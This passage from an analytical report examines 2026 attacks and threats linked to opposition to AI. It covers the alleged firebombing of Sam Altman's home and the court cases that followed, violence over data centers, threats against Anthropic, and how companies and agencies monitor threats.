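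### The defense's answer

Deputy Public Defender Diamond Ward represents Moreno-Gama in the state case. After his first appearance, on April 14, she told reporters that he had been having "an acute mental health crisis" and that the case was "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She also said he is autistic and accused prosecutors of turning vandalism into attempted murder to win a billionaire's support. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone, that his mental health problems were recent, and that they had been trying to get him effective treatment.

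Jenkins answered that her office would have acted the same way for any San Franciscan. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that she also said there was no evidence that the defendant had mental health issues, and that she saw somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be and sought diligently to carry it out.

The main dispute in the state case is about what the defendant intended. In California, attempted murder requires an intent to kill, and an attempt can be a serious crime even if it does very little damage. A gate caught fire and nobody was hurt, so "property crime" fairly describes the result, but it doesn't address the alleged intent. The document is the strongest public evidence of that intent. A letter that begins by supposing that Altman may have survived is very hard to explain unless its author expected that the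 attack might kill him.

The count about the security guard looks weaker, at least on the public evidence. None of the passages prosecutors have quoted mentions guards. Their theory seems to be that he wanted to kill anyone in the house. His alleged remark at the headquarters about killing anyone inside could support that theory, although it came later and was about a different building.

Mental illness could matter as well, because a jury may consider it when deciding whether he actually formed an intent to kill. His planning doesn't settle this, since a psychotic person can travel, book a hotel and write a list. His fear of extinction by AI is not in itself a symptom, because many sane and well-informed people share it. His lawyers would need medical evidence about his state of mind that morning, and the public has not seen any.

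The federal case depends less on this question, because neither charge requires prosecutors to prove that he meant to kill anyone. The property charge requires a target with some connection to interstate commerce, and that connection is much more obvious for OpenAI's headquarters than for a private house.

### The case since May

On May 5, Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, as Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. Ward told reporters that he was a kind, hard-working person who had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI, and she attributed his actions to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm". The interview with Mills partly supports her claim about his advocacy. The judge granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation, according to the Associated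 Press (2026). At his first federal hearing, his federal lawyer, Jodi Linker, did not ask for his release because he was already being held without bail, but she reserved the right to ask later.

In June it emerged that police were looking for a possible accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) summarized records that the San Francisco Chronicle had obtained. They show that Moreno-Gama checked into a San Francisco hotel on April 6. On April 8 a young woman phoned the hotel to request a late checkout for him. He spent that night in Redding, in far northern California, and returned to the hotel on April 9, the day before the attack. Police wanted to identify the woman because her call suggested that he might have been coordinating with somebody.

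This is weak evidence of a conspiracy. A friend, a relative or someone he had met that week could have made the call without knowing of any plan. The trip to Redding is odder, and the authorities have not said why he went or what he did there. The records also describe a firearm that a housekeeper found, two days after the attack, in a room registered to him. That fits the allegation that he brought a gun from Texas, and Villalobos did not list one among the things police took from the suspect at the headquarters. If the gun in the room was his, he apparently left it behind when he went to Altman's home.

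Maxwell also reported that the defense was seeking mental health diversion, which lets a California judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment and dismiss the charges if the treatment goes well. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that at the next hearing, on July 8, the court heard the defendant had a diagnosis that qualified him for diversion, but Ward said the defense was not pursuing it for now. She said he had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment.

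The diagnosis undercuts Jenkins's statement that there was no evidence of mental health issues, but it doesn't show that the defendant was psychotic on April 10 or that illness explains what he allegedly did. Diversion would have left the federal charges in place, which may be one reason to wait, though Ward did not explain the decision.

The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 after Moreno-Gama asked for more time. At such a hearing, prosecutors must show enough evidence to justify a trial. It is unclear whether the hearing took place, or whether police identified the woman who called the hotel. In July, the state and federal cases were both still pending, and no court had convicted him.

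### The gunfire of April 12

At 1:40 a.m. on the Sunday after the firebombing, a car stopped near Altman's home and someone fired a shot from the passenger window, according to a police report first described by the San Francisco Standard and relayed by Fox News (2026). Altman's guards heard the shot, and a camera recorded the license plate as the car drove away. Detectives traced the car to a home in the city, where they arrested a 25-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man and seized three firearms. No one was injured.

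An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the alleged shooting two days after the firebombing had nothing to do with Altman and that there was no indication anyone was targeting his home. This denial is strong evidence, because the company had every reason to take a second attack seriously. The police statement did not mention Altman or suggest a motive. Engadget's *Two suspects have been arrested for allegedly shooting at Sam Altman's house* said that the house might have been the target of a second attack, and Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026) made a similar claim in its headline. The timing made this a natural guess.

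The arrest offense also suggests that police had no evidence that the pair had aimed at Altman's house. Police arrested them for negligent discharge, which in California means firing a gun with gross negligence in a way that could injure or kill someone. They did not arrest them for shooting at an occupied house, which is a separate and more serious crime.

Fox News wrote that the two were "charged" with negligent discharge, while The Advocate wrote that police had arrested them on suspicion of it. The Advocate's wording is safer, because it is unclear whether prosecutors filed charges. Nobody has publicly shown that either person had any interest in AI. Until someone does, the incident does not belong in a count of attacks on AI companies or their leaders.

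### Altman's response

Within hours of the firebombing, Altman published a blog post with a photograph of his husband and their toddler. He wrote that the family normally tries to stay private, but he hoped the picture "might dissuade the next person from throwing a Molotov cocktail at our house". He also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked for calmer rhetoric and tactics, with "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

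Altman linked the attack to a critical profile of him that The New Yorker had published days before. He called the article "incendiary" and said he had underestimated the power of words. He wrote this before the public knew what the suspect had written, and the evidence released since gives little support to the link. Moreno-Gama had told Mills about his fear of extinction in January, and the passages that prosecutors have quoted concern that fear, not Altman's record as a manager. The profile could still have influenced his choice of target or his timing, but no public evidence shows that it did.

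OpenAI thanked the police and said that violence against anyone has no place in a democracy, no matter which lab they work at or which side of the debate they are on. Altman's appeal for calm drew some criticism. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* condemned the attack but found the appeal hollow because Altman himself had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

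### Praise for the attack online

Some people online approved of the attack. Duffy found several X users who called it "justified", and one who called Moreno-Gama and Mangione "heroes". On an anti-AI Reddit forum, someone predicted that such attacks would become much more common if companies kept pushing AI on people, which is closer to a forecast than to praise. Mills reported that anonymous users on Reddit and elsewhere were comparing the suspect to Mangione, and that some went beyond praise and called for someone to finish what he had started, which would mean another attempt on Altman's life.

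These posts show that some people approved of the attack, but not how many. Reporters looked for praise and quoted it without counting the users who condemned or ignored the attack. Anonymous posters can be teenagers, people in other countries or one person posting several times, and shocking posts spread partly because people share them in disgust. Measuring support would require polling a representative sample about the attack, and even then some respondents would say they approved without meaning it.

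It is also hard to tell which posts are serious. Moreno-Gama himself had told Mills in January that people talk about "Luigi-ing" executives all the time and that he had not meant it as a threat. Most people who say it probably don't mean it as one.

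## Shootings, sabotage and threats over data centers

Four days before the firebombing at Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a new data center. Data centers are warehouses full of computers, and AI companies need a lot of them to train and run their systems. Since then, prosecutors have charged a man with trying to blow up a substation that powers a data center, and eight men over an alleged plot in which data centers were one of several grievances. It is much harder in those two cases than in Altman's to tell whether AI was the motive.

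### Why people object to data centers

Data centers are huge buildings near people's homes, and local officials often have to approve them at public meetings, whereas most people never see an AI laboratory. Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026) reports that Natalie Kerby of AI Forensics, an AI accountability group, said data centers bring together worries about the environment, energy costs and the economy that existing movements share.

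The complaint about electricity has some basis. KJZZ's *Arizona utilities scramble to keep up* (2026) reports that La Osa, a now-rejected project outside Eloy, would have drawn 3 gigawatts at its peak, enough for 2.4 million homes in a state with 3.3 million. Data centers' share of peak demand at the utility Arizona Public Service rose from about 5% in 2025 to about 7% in 2026. That utility and its neighbor, the Salt River Project, had only about 10% of their capacity in reserve at their summer peaks, below their targets of 15% and 16%. Residents also fear that they will pay for the new plants and power lines. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade.

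Great Lakes Now (2026) cites a Guardian estimate that planned American data centers could use up to 73 billion gallons of water a year by 2028. That is small nationally, since the country withdraws several times as much every day. But about two-thirds of the planned sites are in drought-affected regions, where a single large user can matter a great deal. Residents also complain about noise, pollution and secret negotiations. Michigan Public (2026) reports that people near a Meta site in Louisiana say their water has turned brown since construction began. Supporters say data centers bring jobs and tax revenue, and developers say they can keep noise and water use very low.

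Organized opposition to data centers grew fast at the start of 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), from a research firm that tracks these disputes, counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 by the end of March 2026, across 49 states. The firm later removed both totals from the page and said only that the number had more than doubled, which is consistent with them. Because groups vary in size, the count is a better guide to how widely opposition has spread than to how many people take part. The firm also counted more than 235,000 petition signatures in those three months and at least 75 blocked or delayed projects, worth about $130 billion. Opposition was not the only cause of the delays, since developers also have to deal with regulators and an aging grid.

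Only 8% of Americans who say they oppose data centers live near one, according to a survey reported by Fortune (2026). An opponent may therefore be angry about a local well, the national power grid or AI itself, and these motives are hard to tell apart after an attack. The figure doesn't show that neighbors mind less than other people, since probably few Americans of any opinion live near a data center.

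### What makes an attack anti-AI

Lists of attacks on AI can mislead, because it is much easier to record what someone attacked than why. Tesla, for example, makes cars but also develops self-driving software and robots, so an arson attack on a dealership can look like an attack on an AI company. In December 2026 a man pleaded guilty to attempted arson at a Tesla sales and service center in Salem, Oregon. Townhall (2026) reports that he threw petrol bombs there in January 2025, damaging seven vehicles and causing at least $500,000 in losses. The account of his plea gives no motive and does not mention AI. He attacked on the day Donald Trump returned to the White House with Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as a prominent ally, so politics is at least as plausible a motive.

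A few months later, someone burned a Tesla Cybertruck at a dealership in Mesa, Arizona. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Cybertruck arson suspect had handwritten map of Tesla dealership* reports that a misspelled "thief" was written on the side of a building. A federal grand jury indicted a 35-year-old man, but it is unclear how his case ended. The graffiti suggests anger at Musk or his company but doesn't mention AI.

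Vandals have also wrecked robotaxis, which run on AI. In June 2025, people set fire to several driverless Waymo cars during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. Empty cars are easy to burn in a riot. Some of the vandals may also have disliked the technology, but the fires alone are not evidence that they did.

Attacks on the power grid are even harder to interpret, because the target may not reveal the motive. In February 2026 a man rammed a car into a substation near Las Vegas and killed himself. CBS News' *Car-ramming incident at power substation near Las Vegas investigated as possible terrorism* (2026) reports that police found books in his hotel room on subjects ranging from white supremacy to environmental extremism, but police reported no connection with data centers. In 2023 another man crashed into a solar plant in the same region and set a transformer on fire. KTNV's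 *Power plant attack near Las Vegas shows security vulnerabilities, echoes 2023 incident* reports that he thought the plant belonged to Tesla and wanted to send a message in support of clean energy.

An attack can reasonably be counted as anti-AI if there is evidence, apart from the choice of target, that the attacker acted mainly because he opposed building or deploying AI, including the data centers it runs on. The best evidence is the attacker's own words. Statements from prosecutors come next, because prosecutors have seen material that the public has not, though they also have a case to win. Suspicious timing is weak evidence, and headlines are weaker still. If an attacker had several grievances, the test is whether he would probably have done the same thing without the one about AI. Incidents with no published motive should be listed separately until someone publishes one.

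The firebombing of Altman's home passes this test if the document prosecutors describe is genuine. The gunfire near his home two days later does not, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*, counted it as a second attack on the house.

### The shots at Ron Gibson's home

Residents of Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood of Indianapolis, had protested for months against a data center that the Los Angeles developer Metrobloks wanted to build there. Earlier industry, including a lead facility, had polluted the area, and residents feared more pollution, according to Wu in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*. On April 1, 2026, opponents packed a meeting where the city's development commission was to vote on rezoning the land. Ron Gibson, the district's councilman, spoke in favor. He said that the plot had sat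 vacant for years and that he would not support the project if he thought it would disadvantage the community. The Miami Herald article says that Gibson voted for the data center, but the decision that day was the commission's to make.

Early on April 6, someone fired 13 shots at Gibson's front door. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* reports that the attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" in a sealed bag on the doorstep. Gibson and his 8-year-old son were at home and unhurt, though bullets landed a few steps from the table where the boy plays. Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" but gave no suspect or motive, and the FBI joined the investigation. Moneywise reported no arrests by that Thursday, and it is unclear whether police have made any since.

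The note is about as direct as evidence of motive can be without a suspect, and the timing, five days after a heated hearing, fits it. There is no sign that someone with a private grudge against Gibson used the dispute as cover, or that someone wanted to discredit the protesters. The shooting therefore belongs on a list of attacks over data centers. It is unclear whether the attacker cared about AI. The note's three words don't mention it, and someone worried about soil and noise could have written them as easily as someone worried about extinction.

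The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group that supports data centers, said opponents' "increasingly heated and false language" had consequences, according to Heatmap. Heatmap's writer objected to "false", since data centers can seriously affect the environment and the cost of living, but agreed that online discussion looked explosive. No suspect has been identified, so nobody can know what the attacker had read.

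Gibson's organized opponents have turned to elections instead. In April, organizers with the Black Church Coalition warned him and other councilors to expect election challenges, and by December opposition to data centers was driving campaigns against incumbents, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

### The explosion at the Mesa substation

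At about 5 a.m. on June 21, 2026, police in Mesa, Arizona, went to check on a person in distress and found a badly injured man inside a fenced substation. The substation belongs to the Salt River Project, a utility, and powers a nearby data center. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say* reported that police at first said the man had been tampering with high-voltage equipment and had been shocked. The utility had no power outages.

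Prosecutors now allege that Xander McLendon, 23, broke into an SRP substation in Mesa and was trying to attach an explosive device to equipment when it caused an explosion and fire. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* reports $148,000 in damage. McLendon suffered severe burns, and police said he was in critical condition. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* reports that he called 911 himself and did not appear before a judge until November 13.

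The Maricopa County Attorney's Office announced McLendon's indictment on November 24. The charges include arson, first-degree burglary, misconduct involving weapons and criminal damage. He is in jail on a $1 million bond, and his trial is due to begin on March 10, 2027. News reports of the indictment include no response from him or a lawyer.

The charges as prosecutors announced them don't include a motive either, and in June a police detective said that it was "still unknown". KJZZ's full headline says that the defendant allegedly tried to blow up a "substation for data centers", but the article says only that the substation serves data centers, not that they were the motive.

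If prosecutors are right about what McLendon did, it was sabotage, but there is not yet enough evidence to call it anti-AI. The connection to a data center makes an anti-AI motive more likely than it would be for a random substation. But Arizona has nearly 100 data centers, so someone attacking the grid there for another reason has a fair chance of hitting equipment that supplies one. Evidence at the trial may settle the question.

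### The alleged plot against the UFC event

Federal prosecutors allege that a group of men planned to attack UFC Freedom 250, a mixed martial arts event held on the White House lawn on June 14, 2026. The men allegedly planned to force an evacuation with drones carrying explosives and then shoot people as they fled. JNS's *Eight indicted in alleged plot to attack UFC Freedom 250 event* lists the alleged targets as President Trump, Vice President JD Vance, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, Musk and others. The Department of Justice says one defendant had also identified members of Congress as potential targets.

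The investigation began four days before the event, when the mother of a 19-year-old in Ohio called the police. According to prosecutors, she said he had been collecting weapons and had joined an online group whose members complained about corrupt officials, the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and "data centers taking up all the water in communities". American support for Israel was another grievance in the case. Agents arrested five men around the weekend of the event and three more over the following weeks.

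On July 9 the Justice Department announced that a grand jury in Columbus, Ohio, had indicted all eight. They are charged with conspiring to provide material support to terrorists and conspiring to commit murder. The murder conspiracy charge carries a potential life sentence. It is unclear how they have pleaded or what has happened in the case since July.

The National reports that the Justice Department named opposition to AI data centers as one of the motives. The public evidence for this is thin. It includes a mother's account of what an online group discussed, and the complaint she relayed was about water. None of the named targets is a data center or an official who had approved one. Musk runs an AI business, but he and everyone else prosecutors named are political figures, and the alleged aim was to destabilize the government. A group with those targets would probably have made much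 the same plan if data centers did not exist, so the case fails the test. If the allegations are true, it does show that the issue has reached people with violent intentions and a long list of other enemies.

### Threats to local officials

Threats are far more common than attacks, though nobody seems to have counted them. In December 2025, Amy Drake, a county councilwoman in Indiana, said someone had "swatted" her family while she was at a data-center meeting. Swatting is making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home. The timing suggests a connection to the dispute, but the caller could have been on either side. The next month, police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a resident who had allegedly threatened to shoot city officials or contractors over a proposed data center, according to Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* (2026).

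Developers also receive threats. Sheriff's deputies in El Centro, California, arrested a 22-year-old for allegedly threatening a data-center developer in a Facebook group, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats*. He faced a felony charge. County officials did not say what he had written, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the alleged threat was.

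Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, resigned in May 2026. "I can't take it anymore. The threats," she told a board meeting. The township is the site of a 1.4-gigawatt data center for OpenAI and Oracle. The board had voted against rezoning farmland for the project, but the dispute ended in a settlement and construction went ahead. In one of the messages Zink cited, the sender hoped board members would die of Lyme disease. Strictly speaking, this is abuse rather than a threat, because the sender could not make it happen, but a part-time official who gets such messages every week may reasonably not care about the difference.

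Local officials are easier to reach than the executives whose companies use the data centers. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, points out that these officials have no security detail and that their home addresses are public. Threats were still in the news that fall, when *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) covered officials who faced them and residents whom police had arrested at public meetings.

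### Arrests at meetings and protests

Police arrested at least 37 people for protesting against data centers between January and early August 2026, according to *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (Morales, 2026). Most had acted peacefully and broken only what the article calls "petty rules".

In February, Darren Blanchard, a farmer, spoke against a proposed data center at a city council meeting in Claremore, Oklahoma. When he went a few seconds over his three-minute limit, the city had him arrested and charged with trespassing. 404 Media's *Farmer Arrested for Speaking Too Long at Datacenter Town Hall* reports that he vowed to fight the charge. On July 22, police in Emporia, Kansas, arrested a high school physics teacher for clapping at a city meeting about a data center planned for 1,000 acres of farmland. According to 404 Media's *Person Opposing Data Center Arrested for Clapping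 at City Meeting*, officers also took the teacher's spouse and brother out in handcuffs on a city commissioner's orders.

Blanchard and the teacher had gone to a public meeting to give their views, so neither case was civil disobedience. An arrest count mostly measures how officials and police respond to protest, so it makes little sense to add these 37 people to a list of shootings and bombings, or to cite the figure as evidence that the opposition is turning violent.

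### Whether any attacker belonged to a group

No public evidence connects any of the violent incidents to one of the 833 opposition groups or to the organizations that campaign against superintelligence, though an attacker may still have belonged to one. Police have not publicly identified the person who shot at Gibson's home, so it is unclear whether that person belongs to a local group. Reports on McLendon mention no affiliation. The men in the UFC case allegedly formed their own group, with tiers based on how far each was willing to go, but it was a private conspiracy and not a campaign against data centers.

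Moreno-Gama comes closest, since he posted on the Discord servers of PauseAI and Stop AI, but PauseAI denies that he was ever a formal member. Kirchner belonged to an organized group, but nobody has accused him of attacking an AI company.

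## How companies and governments track threats

Threats against AI companies are much more common than attacks, and many of the threats have little to do with anti-AI activism. Any of them can still end up in a company's files, a police report or an intelligence bulletin. Companies and officials then cite these records as evidence that opposition to AI is turning dangerous.

### How a message becomes a police record

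A threat may arrive by email, in a social media post, in a chat with an AI system or in person at the front desk. Someone at the company judges whether it is credible, meaning whether the sender seems willing and able to carry it out. The company can then ignore the sender, keep monitoring them, close their account or call the police, who judge the threat for themselves.

A Florida case shows these steps clearly, although the alleged target was a sheriff's office rather than an AI company. On September 26, 2026, a woman allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the office, and the next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes the response, based on the arrest report. Anthropic monitors chats for threatening phrases and can pass the more serious ones to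 human reviewers, who in this case went to the police. Deputies detained her at home, and she faces a felony charge. She said she had used Claude as a diary. Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them, so her lawyer may argue that a chat with a machine doesn't count. It is unclear how she has pleaded.

Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose a user's information when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. The company has not explained why it referred particular chats, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement, but it leaves out referrals the company makes on its own. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many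 users Anthropic reports, or how many of them were dangerous. *Anthropic's New Privacy Policy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the software that first flags a chat can't distinguish a novelist drafting a murder from a real threat. Human reviewers are meant to catch such mistakes, but they too see only the text.

Companies can also fail to report someone who is dangerous. OpenAI's safety team flagged an 18-year-old's conversations about gun violence but did not alert the police, because the chats fell below its threshold for referral, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. The 18-year-old later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the province is suing OpenAI.

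Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has some sympathy for the companies because they could be liable if they stay silent and a crime follows. He also expects them to report too many people as public hatred of the companies grows, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. A mistaken report does the company little harm, but it may bring armed police to the user's door. Reports could therefore rise a lot even if the number of dangerous people stayed the same.

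### The threats against Anthropic

Apart from the Altman case, the best-documented threats against an AI company in 2026 concern Anthropic. The first three incidents below are documented in police records that The Wall Street Journal obtained for an investigation republished by Hindustan Times. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026) describes the other two, which began as chats with Claude.

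| Date in 2026 | What the person reportedly said or wrote | What the police did |
|---|---|---|
| April 15 | A man in the lobby told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone | Made no arrest |
| April | A man who had applied for a job under a fake name threatened to skin employees' children as "punishment" for the alleged theft of his work | Recorded a terroristic threat but made no arrest |
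| June | An Oklahoma customer who wanted a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol | Took a report from Anthropic |
| August 14 | A San Francisco man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had chief executive Dario Amodei "in his sights" | Had not arrested him by September 4 |
| November 24 | A South Korean man, angry at Claude's answers, told it he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Searched his home on December 2 and found no explosives |

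None of these people is known to belong to a campaign group or to have demanded a halt to AI. The Oklahoma man was angry about money and being unable to reach a human. The job applicant's complaint about stolen work resembles what illustrators say about AI firms, but he had wanted to work for Anthropic, so a personal grudge seems more likely. He said he had "no actual desire to physically harm anyone". The man in the lobby turned up five days after the firebombing at Altman's home, holding an envelope with the executive's name on it, and said he was bringing a warning. He is the hardest to classify because he may have known of a real danger, imagined one or been making a threat of his own.

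Anthropic waited four days before telling San Francisco police about the rifle message. The investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in The American Prospect that the company then refused to show officers the messages, citing its internal policy. The police had to rely on Anthropic's description, which made it hard to judge how serious the man was. He later told a newspaper that he had been joking. In the Korean case, Anthropic sent the chats and the user's information to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. Anthropic has not explained why it shared the messages in one case but not the other.

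The Korean man also said he had been joking. The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* reports that police closed the case, while Freedom Bunker reports that they were still considering whether he could face charges for a threat made to a chatbot rather than in public. The reports may both be right if officers ended the search for explosives and left the legal question to someone else. The search came eight days after the message, which would have been far too late to stop him if he had meant the threat and been able to reach California.

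Reporters found these five cases through police records and news of arrests and searches, so the cases aren't a random sample and can't show what share of all threats comes from activists. They do show that a company's count of threats may include bad jokes and messages from angry customers or people in distress, so the count can rise without an increase in anti-AI violence.

### What the threat figures count

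Liferaft, which scans social media and the dark web on behalf of large corporations, found that digital threats against AI chiefs and data centers grew sevenfold between late February and May 2026, then declined somewhat in June. The Journal's article gives neither the starting number nor Liferaft's definition of a threat, so the rise could have been from 10 posts to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000. If the firm counted every post that wished an executive dead, its total would include "Luigi" jokes and posts by Reddit users who wanted someone to finish off Altman.

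The period began before the shots at Ron Gibson's home and the firebombing, both in April, and ended soon after them. People post a great deal about violence in the weeks after a famous attack, mostly in reaction to the news. Comparing two dates can't separate such a burst from steady growth, though the decline in June fits a burst slightly better. The figure also combines executives with data centers, so a rise in local disputes over land and water could account for much of it.

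Liferaft sells threat monitoring, so it benefits from a high number, though that doesn't make the figure false. Its chief executive, Jonathan Graff, told the Journal he was surprised by "how bad it's gotten over such a short period of time". The reported decline in June counts a little in the firm's favor. The figure is reasonable evidence that hostile talk increased that spring, but it only weakly suggests that more people were preparing to attack anyone.

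Equilar, which analyzes company filings, found that 38.1% of technology companies in the S&P 500 disclosed spending on executive protection in 2025, up from 26.8% in 2021. Public companies generally have to disclose what they spend on an executive's personal security, so this figure depends much less on anyone's judgment about what counts as a threat. But the index contains only about 70 technology companies, so the increase comes to roughly eight firms. The index also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was publicly traded in 2025.

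The figure doesn't show why companies spent the money. The murder of Brian Thompson in December 2024 probably frightened boards in every industry, and technology executives had also become richer and more famous since 2021. The biggest individual increases don't show the reason either. Oracle's spending rose 85.5% in a year to $5.6 million, most of it for security at the home of its co-founder Larry Ellison. The company's disclosures cite "specific threats and safety concerns" without linking them to AI. Palantir's spending rose 150% to nearly $3 million, but it also has enemies because of its work for the military and immigration authorities.

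### How companies protect their staff

Technology companies increasingly ask for armed guards, according to a Silicon Valley security firm that supplies them. Executives tend to prefer guards who don't look like bodyguards. AI companies also discourage employees from wearing corporate logos, as OpenAI did during its lockdown in November 2025. Corgi, an AI insurance company with about 200 employees, hired extra security for its San Francisco café after someone vandalized its free shuttle bus. Its chief executive said passersby shout or curse outside every day, some of them about rents and water.

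Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024. A member of its security staff wrote online that his job in 2025 was to protect Amodei, but that it soon grew to cover the founders, other top executives and their families around the world. The company also tracks people whose behavior worries it, using what a spokesman called a "person-of-interest process", and says this lets it catch signs of escalation early. It was already tracking several of the people in the incidents it reported to police. In a job listing for a *Protective Intelligence Analyst*, Anthropic asks applicants to weigh patterns of concerning behavior, signs of escalation toward violence, and mitigating factors. This approach is standard in threat assessment, and it is sensible because it focuses on what people do and not only on what they believe.

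Money spent on executives does not necessarily reach security guards. In early September 2026, the guards who patrol OpenAI's and Anthropic's campuses authorized a strike over pay, and their union's president asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Anthropic told employees it would be best to work from home.

Some executives have responded to the hostility by saying less. The Journal found that some avoid discussing AI, and that industry leaders who had given dire warnings about jobs now prefer to talk about its benefits. If fear is part of the reason, the public is losing warnings from people who know the technology well.

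### The reports that Anthropic monitors activists

In September 2026, several outlets reported that Anthropic was building a system to watch its opponents. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, added that the company lists activism as a "global threat". Common Dreams described a "pre-crime" system, a reference to the Philip K. Dick story in which police arrest people before they commit crimes. All of these reports trace back to Boguslaw's September 9 article, which relied mainly on a job posting and a podcast.

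The August posting was for an enterprise intelligence specialist, paying $180,000 to $230,000. The job included investigating "global threats including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism" and foreign states' targeting of the AI industry. The posting didn't qualify "activism" with a word such as "violent" or "unlawful". This may be careless drafting, since corporate security teams often track demonstrations to keep entrances open and staff safe. But a campaigner could reasonably object to seeing activism listed alongside terrorism.

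In the 2025 podcast, two Anthropic security managers spoke with the head of Samdesk, a contractor that sends the company alerts about risks. One said that during an executive's visit to a major city, Samdesk gave about an hour's notice that organizers had moved a protest forward. Anthropic then brought the executive into the hotel by another entrance. In the remarks Boguslaw quotes, the manager doesn't say what the protest was about, so it may have had nothing to do with AI. As a guest on a supplier's podcast, the manager also had some reason to make the product sound valuable.

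"Pre-crime" seems to be Boguslaw's own term. The closest remark he quotes is from a manager who wanted to move from reacting to information toward "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management". That could mean profiling dissidents, but it could equally mean checking whether a man who has sent ten angry letters has bought a gun. Common Dreams made the evidence look stronger by writing that the advertised job would use a "pre-crime" approach. It also dated the August rifle message a year too early.

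The documents show that Anthropic pays people to follow activism and buys alerts about protests. They do not show the company infiltrating groups, reading activists' private messages because of their politics or keeping a list of peaceful campaigners. Its defense is weakest on the person-of-interest process, because the company has not said what gets someone included or how a harmless person gets removed. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment and does not appear to have answered his article publicly since. Its fullest explanation is still its July statement to the Journal, which was about catching escalation early and did not mention protest.

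### The bulletins on "anti-technology extremists"

US agencies had begun to write about opponents of AI well before the attacks of April 2026. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* describes an investigation by Boguslaw that Wired published on May 26. It was based on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. The reports refer to "anti-technology extremists", a term researchers and agencies use for those who commit or support violence against technology and the people who build it. Boguslaw did not find the term in any public FBI or Homeland Security guide.

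Analysts in New York predicted that the "chaotic atmosphere" created by AI might lead to large protests that turn into unrest and extremist violence. The Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center, whose region has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, listed "observation" and "photography" of these facilities as suspicious activity, according to Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026). People who watch or photograph a data center may be planning sabotage, but they may also be residents preparing for a zoning hearing, journalists or hobby photographers. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told Wired that suspicious activity reports are very unreliable and let officers "see what they want to see in the facts".

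A December 4, 2025, bulletin from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, part of the Philadelphia police department, gives the fullest view of how analysts reason. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) made it public the following June. The center's analysts judged that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers. They had "medium confidence" in a possible physical or cyber threat to data centers in the region but admitted they lacked specific information about any plan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026).

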